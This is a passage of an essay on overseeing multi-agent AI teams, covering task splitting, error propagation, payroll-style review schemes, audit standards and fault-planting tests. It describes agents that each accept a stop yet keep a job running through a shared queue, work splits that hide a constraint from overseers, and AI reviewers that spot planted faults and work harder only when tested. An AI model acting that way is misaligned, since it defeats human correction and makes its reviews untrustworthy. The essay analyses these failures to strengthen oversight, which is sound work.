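The argument's last step, from good members to a good team, also has a problem. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents can each be corrigible, or willing to accept correction, while the group is not. For example, each agent might stop when a person tells it to, but first return its unfinished work to a shared queue. Another agent then picks up that work, so the job continues although every agent has obeyed. An agent that understood the whole arrangement could prevent this, but testing whether that agent obeys would not reveal the problem.

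Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, also points out that developers rarely test for such effects. The only tests of several agents together that Anderson found in their safety reports were some basic ones for Claude Opus 5 and a business simulation called Vending Bench Arena.

### Which jobs a team can share

Some jobs are much easier to divide than others, even when no ethical limits are involved. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this by drawing each step of a job as a point on a graph. They link a later step to an earlier one if removing the earlier step from the agent's record would noticeably lower the expected score. A bridge edge is a link whose removal would split the graph into two separate pieces.

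Suppose an agent compares rents in Lisbon and Oslo. The steps in researching each city depend heavily on one another, but only one figure from each city goes into the comparison. The links carrying those two figures are bridges, so two subagents could research the cities separately. Now suppose an agent is writing a program in which the layout of the data affects both the search function and the tests, and the search function also affects the tests. These three links form a triangle. None of them is a bridge, because removing any one leaves all three parts connected.

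Dividing the work at a bridge can save a lot of reading. If an agent rereads its whole record before every step, it reads 4,950 earlier steps in total over a job of 100 equally long steps. Two agents doing 50 steps each read 2,450 between them, plus at most 50 for carrying one result across the bridge. Yuan and colleagues prove that cutting at a true bridge never increases the total amount of reading.

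The difficulty is that nobody knows the full graph until the job is finished, so a team has to guess where the bridges will be. Yuan and colleagues built a system, SAIGE, that starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge and lets agents fetch one another's results when they need them. They compared it with a single agent and three existing team methods. These are the scores with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

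| Type of task | Single agent | Existing team methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line jobs | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| Writing a whole code repository | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday tasks | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

All three existing methods did worse than a single agent on both kinds of programming, but two did better on research and everyday tasks. The pattern was similar with a second model. The researchers examined the records afterwards and found that the programming tasks had fewer bridges.

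More agents did not always help. On the everyday tasks, SAIGE's score rose from 62.5 with at most two agents to 71.8 with four, then fell to 64.0 with six. Six agents also used almost twice as many input tokens as four. These tasks had an average of 2.82 bridges, and cutting them leaves an average of 3.82 pieces, so one would expect about four agents to work best. Letting subagents create their own subagents also lowered the score.

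This method can hide a constraint from an overseer, because the links depend on what the score measures. If the score in the news task were the number of views, removing the misinformation limit from an agent's record would probably raise the expected score. The graph would then show no dependency on the limit, and a manager could make an apparently ideal split that left it out. If the score also penalized false articles, the limit would be linked to many steps, and the work would have fewer clean dividing points unless every agent had its own copy of the limit.

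Anthropic's experiments also suggest that agents can avoid conflicts without really working together. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. In the largest teams, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each proposed about 900 changes but merged few, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent worked only in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both merged a large share of its changes and did substantial shared work.

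None of the games was good. They ran too fast or too slowly for people, and players could not understand the interfaces. Anthropic attributes much of this to the models' poor taste, so better coordination might not have fixed the games. But an overseer who looked only at the share of changes merged would have thought some of these projects were going well.

### How far an error travels

When one agent's work depends on another's, a mistake can pass through several later stages that each do their part correctly. Suppose the first agent should pass on 12 but passes on 15, the second doubles the number, and the third adds 4. The third agent gets 34 instead of 28. A reviewer who checks only the third agent's addition, 30 + 4, will find no error.

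*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on chains of calculations like this one, with faults planted in them. When a tool failed openly, Claude always recovered by doing the calculation by hand. When an instruction was ambiguous, Claude reached the right final answer 30% of the time. It never recovered from three kinds of hidden fault, including false information in the material it was given. Retrying didn't help, because the false information was still there on the second attempt.

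For faults other than tool failures, the error corrupted an average of 0.93 later stages in a chain of three and 4.67 in a chain of seven. Much of this growth was inevitable because the researchers made each stage depend on the one before. They also used one agent for all the stages, so the test shows how errors spread through dependent work rather than how a real team would respond. The hidden faults were still the hardest to recover from when the researchers presented the same sums as a loan application, and two other Claude models showed a similar pattern.

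In a follow-up test, Chen and colleagues gave Claude the correct value from the earlier stage and permission to fix anything that looked wrong. It recovered from 67% of the faults that were not tool failures, compared with 8% when it had the same permission but not the correct value. Permission to fix mistakes was therefore of little use without something reliable to check the work against.

A coordinator can provide that comparison. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers a team of n agents that each make a mistake with probability p, independently of one another, and assumes that one uncaught mistake spoils the result. If a coordinator catches a share d of the mistakes, the team fails with probability

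1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

If each of ten agents has a 2% chance of error, the team fails 18% of the time without a coordinator, about nine times as often as one agent doing one part. A coordinator who catches three-quarters of the mistakes reduces this to about 5%. A coordinator who reads only the word "done" from each agent catches none, so the failure rate stays at 18%.

The paper also cites other work that measured errors 17.2 times as often as with a single agent when agents worked independently, and 4.4 times as often with central coordination. The paper warns against using these figures in its formula because they combine results from different tasks and designs.

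Coordination also spreads a limited token budget over more turns. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations on six benchmarks, giving each about the same total number of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per trial on average. Hybrid teams, which combine a coordinator with direct messages between agents, took about 44 turns, compared with about seven for a single agent. They therefore had roughly 110 tokens per turn instead of 670, which left less room to mention a detail that another agent might need. The study's error amplification ratio did not noticeably help predict performance after the analysis accounted for other factors, so a high ratio alone is not a good reason to reject a team.

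### A thousand agents and one theorem

SAIGE worked best with four agents, but a team at Anthropic has used 1,000 on a single job. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The original proof had taken dozens of agents 11 days under a researcher's direction. The new one used a third as many output tokens and was one-seventh as long.

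The researchers gave the team 60 statements to prove: the theorem and 59 intermediate results. The lead was told to split up and assign the work, and the helpers were to ask the lead if a task was unclear. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine without internet access. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. An automatic grader checked each proof they submitted.

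The first attempts at the original proof failed because agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. A platform called Prove2Me solved this with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller ones it depended on, so agents could see which pieces were ready to work on. The new experiment replaced the platform with ordinary tools, and the agents kept track of the project in the database, which they organized themselves.

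It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from having 1,000 agents. They used a newer model and were repeating a proof that another team had completed. They also started with 47 lemmas from that proof, a one-sentence sketch of the approach, and the list of intermediate statements, so the earlier team had already done some of the hardest work of dividing the proof into parts.

The job also suited a large team because the agents could not lose its main requirement. Each statement specified exactly what a helper had to prove, and Lean would reject a proof that didn't establish it, even if another agent approved it. In the news task, the 5% limit was in the requirements, but one agent could approve another's code without testing it against the limit. The agents had articles with fact-checked labels, so they could have run the program and counted the false articles before accepting the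 code. The bank's consultants had no such test for whether a lending plan was exploitative, and depended on one agent objecting and the others listening.

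## Choosing what the reviewers of parts must pass on

Lean could check how a thousand agents' work fitted together, but most jobs have no such program, so the overseer has to decide what each reviewer of a part should report. An invented payroll system shows how much depends on that decision. Six AI agents build it, and a separate reviewer checks each agent's part:

- Staff keeps people's pay rates, addresses and bank accounts.
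- Hours collects timesheets.
- Pay multiplies hours by pay rates.
- Deductions subtracts tax and other charges, such as the cost of a uniform.
- Transfers sends the money.
- Queries handles employees' requests, including new bank accounts and advances on wages.

A judge reads the six reports and decides whether the company can start using the system.

The agent in charge listed 11 dependencies, marked with an X in this design structure matrix.

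| Depends on: | Staff | Hours | Pay | Deductions | Transfers | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | – | | | | | X |
| **Hours** | X | – | | | | |
| **Pay** | X | X | – | | | |
| **Deductions** | X | ? | X | – | | |
| **Transfers** | X | | | X | – | X |
| **Queries** | X | | | | X | – |

The question mark is a dependency that the agent in charge missed.

### Four faults that pass every local check

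The Hours part writes seven and a half hours as 7.30, meaning 7 hours and 30 minutes, but the Pay part reads 7.30 as a decimal. At $20 an hour, the worker gets $146 instead of $150. Neither part's reviewer sees a mistake, because the timesheet and the multiplication are each correct on their own.

The company also wants nobody's monthly pay to be wrong by more than $5. Hours, Pay, Deductions and Transfers all round in the company's favour, and each costs a typical employee $1.50 a month. Each reviewer finds an error well under $5 and passes the part, but the employee loses a total of $6 a month.

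In its original request, the company said that uniform charges must never take anyone below the minimum wage. The agent in charge left this rule out when it divided the work, so no other agent or reviewer received it. Suppose the minimum is $15 an hour and a part-time employee earns $620 for 40 hours. Deductions takes $60 for a uniform, which leaves $14 an hour before tax. To follow the rule, Deductions would need the hours each person worked, which is the dependency marked with a question mark.

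The last fault depends on three parts. Queries accepts a new bank account number by email. Staff records the new account immediately and notifies the employee by letter, which takes two days to arrive. Transfers pays advances within an hour. A thief who writes to Queries in an employee's name can change the account, ask for an advance and have the money before the letter arrives. The theft would fail if Queries phoned the employee first, if Staff waited for a reply to the letter, or if Transfers held payments to new accounts for a week. This is an emergent failure, because no single part or link between two parts is enough to cause it.

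### Six ways to organise the review

| What the judge relies on | Hours format | Rounding | Minimum wage | Stolen advance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail reports | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Almost nothing beyond the local checks |
| Declared assumptions, compared across parts | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught only if a reviewer declares the timing | Writing the declarations and comparing them at 11 interfaces |
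| Numerical allowances | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed | Rejecting some acceptable systems |
| The overall question, put to every reviewer | Probably missed | Missed | Caught if the question includes the rule | Probably missed | Longer reviews and more false alarms |
| An integrator with access to the raw work | Probably caught | Probably caught | Caught if the integrator reads the original request | Possibly caught | Expert time, which grows quickly with the system |
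| Tests of the whole | Caught | Caught | Caught only if the tester knows the rule | Caught only if a test tries it | A realistic copy of the system and independent right answers |

Declarations are an informal version of assume-guarantee reasoning in which a person or program compares the two sides of every interface. A vague declaration is useless, since the reviewers of Hours and Pay could both write "hours". The form should ask for a sample value. If one reviewer writes that seven and a half hours appears as 7.30 and the other writes 7.50, the judge can see the mismatch without reading any code.

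*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023), a study of cloud computing, suggests what else to put on the form. It examined failures between systems that each behaved correctly by their own specifications. Such failures caused 11 of 55 publicly reported incidents at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In one, a monitor that Google no longer used reported a usage of zero, and another system treated this as a sign that Google's user-ID service needed less capacity. The resulting outage affected YouTube and Gmail.

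Company reports had few details, so the researchers also studied 120 failures between open-source systems. Of those that involved data, 82% came from mismatched metadata, mostly names, addresses and the structure of tables. Another common problem was one system silently overwriting another's settings. A declaration form could start with questions about metadata and overwritten settings.

Declarations can even expose the stolen advance. Suppose the reviewer of Staff writes that the letter protects employees as long as no money reaches a new account for a week, and the reviewer of Transfers writes that advances arrive within an hour. Comparing those two statements reveals the danger, although the theft involves three parts. But the reviewer of Staff must first realize that the letter only helps if the money moves slowly.

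Asking every reviewer the overall question mainly helps with the minimum wage. A reviewer who reads the company's original request can see that nothing in Deductions enforces the minimum wage rule. The experiments with GPT-5-mini suggest that displaying the question beside the subtasks isn't enough and that somebody has to answer it. Asking it doesn't help with rounding, because a reviewer who finds a $1.50 error can honestly say that this part won't make anyone's pay wrong by more than $5.

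An integrator who can open all six parts has everything needed to find all four faults, but may still miss them. Pratt & Whitney's six integration teams did not prevent two costly mistakes. Testing the whole depends less on someone noticing a connection between parts. A tester can invent an employee who works seven and a half hours a day, calculate the correct pay by hand and compare it with the amount transferred. However, tests come late, when changes cost more, and the tester has to know the right result.

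A sensible combination for this system would be declarations with sample values, a numerical report of errors, and at least one reviewer who checks the original request. Together, these would catch the first three faults without anyone reading all the code. Catching the stolen advance would still depend on a thoughtful declaration, an alert integrator or the right test.

### Small errors in large companies

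Auditors deal with the rounding fault on a larger scale. One firm usually signs off the accounts of a group of companies, while other auditors may check some of the subsidiaries. The IAASB, an international board that sets auditing standards, defines aggregation risk in its *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022) as the probability that errors nobody has found or corrected add up to more than is acceptable in the group's accounts. The standard applies to financial periods that began on or after 15 December 2023.

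The group auditor sets a working limit for errors in the group's accounts and a lower limit for each subsidiary. Suppose the group's limit is €7 million and there are ten similar subsidiaries.

| Limit for each subsidiary | Total if every error reaches the limit in the same direction | Typical total if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| €7 million | €70 million | €22 million |
| €2.2 million | €22 million | €7 million |
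| €0.7 million | €7 million | €2.2 million |

The last column assumes that errors are as likely to be too high as too low and have a standard deviation equal to the limit. They partly cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, times the limit. Most real errors would be smaller than this.

Only the €0.7 million limit guarantees that the total stays within €7 million, but it requires far more checking. The standard allows the subsidiaries' limits to add up to more than the group's limit. The group auditor uses professional judgement to set them, normally lower when the group's figures come from more subsidiaries.

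The middle option fails for the payroll system because the rounding errors all favour the company, so they add up. Four parts contribute to the fault, and the same square-root rule would allow each an error of $5/√4, or $2.50. If each part had an error of $1.50, all four would pass and the employee would still lose $6. Dividing the $5 equally would allow each part only $1.25, so all four would fail. But like the 33 kg limit on each part of a 100 kg product, an equal split would also reject some acceptable systems.

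Auditors reduce this problem by reporting amounts as well as applying limits. The group auditor sets a second, much lower threshold, and subsidiaries' auditors must report every error above it. If that threshold is €0.2 million and each of the ten subsidiaries overstates its profit by €1.5 million, every error is below the €2.2 million limit, but the group auditor can add up the reports and find a total overstatement of €15 million. The subsidiaries' auditors must also report signs of management bias, which could indicate that errors won't cancel out. In the payroll system, reviewers could report the size and direction of every error above ten cents.

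The standard also covers mismatched assumptions. If a subsidiary's accounting policies differ from the group's, the group auditor must evaluate whether its figures were adjusted properly. The group auditor must also confirm that the figures a subsidiary's auditor examined are the ones that went into the group's accounts. If a subsidiary's auditor discovers a previously unknown related party, such as a company that a director secretly owns, the group auditor must be told and may pass the information on to the other auditors.

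### The account that did not exist

The Italian dairy company Parmalat collapsed in December 2003, after Bank of America said that an account supposedly holding €3.95 billion for Bonlat, a Parmalat subsidiary in the Cayman Islands, did not exist. Deloitte's Italian firm audited the group, but Grant Thornton's Italian firm audited Bonlat. Grant Thornton had asked the bank to confirm the balance, but reportedly sent the request through Parmalat's own mail service, and the confirmation it received was forged.

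Bonlat's auditor had found no error to report, so a lower limit for reporting errors would not have helped. Deloitte could have added up the subsidiaries' figures correctly and still included €3.95 billion that did not exist. It needed to know how Grant Thornton had obtained the confirmation, or to ask the bank itself. The group's accounts also showed that Parmalat kept borrowing heavily even though it claimed to have billions in cash, a clue that an auditor of one subsidiary could easily miss.

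The revised standard requires the group auditor to be involved in the other auditors' work and to consider whether to read more of their documentation. ICAEW, an accountancy body, explains in its guide *The changing nature of group audits* that these other auditors now count as part of the group's engagement team. These changes make it more likely that someone will ask where a confirmation came from, but don't guarantee it. An overseer of AI agents could ask reviewers to state the source of their evidence. For example, if the reviewer of Transfers checked a list of payments, the judge should know whether the list came from the bank or from Transfers.

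### How many parts to examine together

The stolen advance involves three parts. In a large system, a judge can't examine every combination. Six parts make 15 pairs and 20 groups of three, while 50 parts make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Data on software failures give some idea of how complicated a combination has to be to cause trouble.

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger a failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the count is two. They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data and compared the results with earlier studies. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) published fuller figures in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*. The table gives the percentage of failures that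 needed no more than the stated number of conditions.

| Number of conditions: | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medical devices** | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Web browser** | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| **Web server** | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| **NASA database** | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Network security** | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
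| **Aircraft collision avoidance** | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

No failure needed more than six conditions. In a tutorial, SBA Research (2019), an Austrian security research centre, added data from systems including the MySQL database and the NeoKylin operating system, and again found no failure that needed more than six. The records are incomplete, though. Only 109 of 342 medical device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. People may also never have triggered failures that need very unusual combinations, or may not have recognized them.

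Other results are less reassuring. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing of Industrial Embedded* (2020) describes tests of train-control software with planted faults. Testing every combination of two values caught 52% of the faults on average, and testing every combination of four caught only 60%. The behaviour of such programs also depends on timing and on the exact values of continuous inputs, which these tests did not cover well. Kuhn and colleagues had warned that the approach might work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. They also cite tests of planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, where trying all pairs of inputs found more than 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the interface bugs.

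These counts are of conditions, so an overseer can't treat them as numbers of parts. A payroll bug that affects only part-time staff who work overtime on a public holiday needs three conditions, but all three could lie inside Pay. The rounding fault needs no special conditions, because it affects everybody, yet it involves four parts. A low count means that a fairly small number of tests of the whole system can trigger most failures, but it doesn't mean that comparing parts in pairs is enough.

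One test can cover many combinations at once. Suppose the payroll system has ten yes-or-no settings, such as whether an employee has just changed bank accounts and whether they have asked for an advance. Testing every case would take 1,024 tests, but Kuhn and colleagues show that 13 well-chosen tests cover every combination of any three settings. Covering larger combinations, or settings with more options, takes many more tests.

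Testing larger combinations doesn't always find much more. In *Investigating the Effects of T-Wise Interaction Sampling for Vulnerability Discovery in Highly-Configurable*, Bächle, Hofmayer and colleagues searched for possible security flaws in three programs that users can build with different features. To cover every combination of three features instead of two, they had to examine more than 100 versions of each program, and they found few additional warnings, with none in one program. They thought pairs gave the best balance. Pairs may be reasonable for a routine search, but a company would want to test larger combinations wherever a failure could let someone steal wages.

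How thoroughly tests cover the combinations seems to matter. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, compared 295,624 sets of tests and found that the share of value combinations a set covers is a valid predictor of how well the set detects faults. The judge could ask for that share along with the test results.

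Tang and colleagues also tested two widely used data systems, Spark and Hive, together and found 15 new discrepancies in how the two exchange data. Developers had acknowledged nine of them when the paper appeared. Most of the 120 failures they had studied earlier caused a crash, which is easy to notice, but the stolen advance would not crash anything. In a test with a new account and a request for an advance, the money would arrive as Transfers intended. To notice the theft, the tester would have to know that the request did not come from the employee.

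### When a short report is enough

Tests can show that parts work together on particular days, but the judge may also need to compare complete records. Suppose Deductions keeps a million-character list of what each employee should receive, and Transfers keeps an equally long list of what it sent. The judge wants to know whether the lists are identical. Communication complexity, the study of how much information people must exchange to answer a joint question, provides a method that requires surprisingly little communication.

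Each reviewer treats the list as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates it at a random number x that the judge has given to both, and reports the remainder after dividing by a large prime. This remainder is the list's fingerprint. As a small example, let the lists be (3, 1, 4) and (3, 5, 2), and let the prime be 101. The polynomials are

3 + x + 4x² and 3 + 5x + 2x².

At x = 10 they equal 413 and 253, which leave remainders of 9 and 51, so the lists must differ. Of the 101 possible values of x, only 0 and 2 give matching remainders. In general, two different lists of n numbers can match for at most n − 1 values of x. With a million characters and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, the chance that different lists produce the same fingerprint is less than one in two trillion. Each reviewer sends the judge 19 digits instead of a million characters.

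The judge should choose x only after the lists are final, because an agent that knew x would be 2 could replace the first list with the second, and both fingerprints would still be 21. The reviewers must also use the same x. If they make separate random choices that they cannot share, the length of their reports must grow roughly with the square root of the list's length.

Matching fingerprints show only that the records are the same, not that they are right or that two agents interpret them the same way. Hours and Pay could hold identical copies of a timesheet with the entry 7.30, and the fingerprints would match even if the agents disagreed about what 7.30 means.

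Some other joint questions have no such shortcut. Suppose Staff has a list of people who have left the company, Transfers has a list of people it paid this month, and the judge wants to know whether anyone is on both. Imagine the reviewer of Staff could send the same report for two different lists of leavers. Someone, say Ana, would be on only one of those lists. If Transfers had paid only Ana, the right answer would be yes for one list and no for the other, but the judge would receive the same reports both times, so the scheme would fail the preservation test.

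Every possible list therefore needs its own report. With 1,000 people there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, so the report needs at least 1,000 bits, one for each person. The same argument applies to comparing records if the judge must never be wrong, but random fingerprints allow shorter reports by accepting a tiny risk of error. Randomness doesn't help nearly as much with finding a name on both lists. By 1992 Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger, and separately Alexander Razborov, had proved that even if the reviewers make random choices and send messages back and forth, the number of bits they must exchange in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of people.

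A thousand bits is easy to send, and if only five people have left, the reviewer can name them. But the judge might want to know whether anything in one agent's log of ten million actions conflicts with anything in another's. If that question has the same structure as the one about leavers, the reviewers may have to pass on nearly everything. Giving an integrator, or a program, direct access to both logs would then make more sense than asking for a better summary.

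### Planting faults to measure what a scheme misses

An overseer who has chosen a scheme can test it on a copy of the system:

1. Plant a fault that crosses two or more parts, and change each altered part's own specification to match it.
2. Have the reviewers carry out their local checks, and discard the fault if one of those checks catches it.
3. Have the reviewers write their reports, and mix them with reports on copies that have no planted fault.
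4. Ask the judge to accept or reject each copy.
5. For every planted fault the judge missed, work out where the information went missing.

The unaltered copies are necessary because a judge who rejected everything would catch every planted fault. The last step shows what to fix. If no reviewer saw the relevant fact, the overseer has to change how the work is divided. If a reviewer saw it and left it out, the report form needs another question. If the reports contained it, the judge needs help comparing them.

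Suppose the judge catches 14 of 20 planted faults. The best estimate is that the scheme catches 70% of such faults, but with so few trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 88%. Even if the judge caught all 20, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%.

The result can also help estimate how many real faults remain. The software engineer Harlan Mills proposed this idea for ordinary bugs in the early 1970s. If the same scheme catches 70% of the real faults in a large system and finds 21, the system had about 30, and about nine remain. Because the 70% is uncertain, the number remaining could be anywhere from three to 25.

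This calculation assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which may be false. In the software studies above, testing all pairs of conditions did worst in the two studies with planted faults, catching 53% of them in the collision-avoidance system and 52% in the train software. Planted faults may have been harder to find than real ones, or control software for aircraft and trains may be harder to test. In a payroll system, planted faults could instead be easier to find, because a tester in a hurry might plant only obvious mismatches in units or dates.

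Faults can also hide one another. If Hours rounds down by $1.50 and Pay rounds up by $1.50, a test of final pay will find neither fault. Okun, Black and Yesha (2004) studied faults that tests detect separately but not together, and proved that this doesn't happen with some important kinds of fault in simple logical expressions. There is no such guarantee for six agents, so a tester should plant most faults one at a time and then try some combinations.

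Some failures take time to develop. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) is about faults that spread from one component of a cloud system to another and then sustain themselves. In the payroll system, a late payment could prompt employees to write to Queries, and their messages could slow Transfers and delay more payments. A reviewer who examined one month's records might see only a few late payments.

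AI reviewers may also learn to recognize planted faults, particularly if the faults all come from the same template, and then work harder on tests than on ordinary reviews. The tester can make this less likely by varying the faults and planting them in routine work, as long as nobody can use the altered copies to pay people.

The test also covers only the faults the tester thinks to plant. Someone working only from the six agents' assignments would never think to break the minimum-wage rule, because the assignments don't mention it. The judge could then catch every planted fault and still miss the real system underpaying part-time staff. To avoid this, the tester should work from the company's original request and ask people who know payroll law what the request leaves out.
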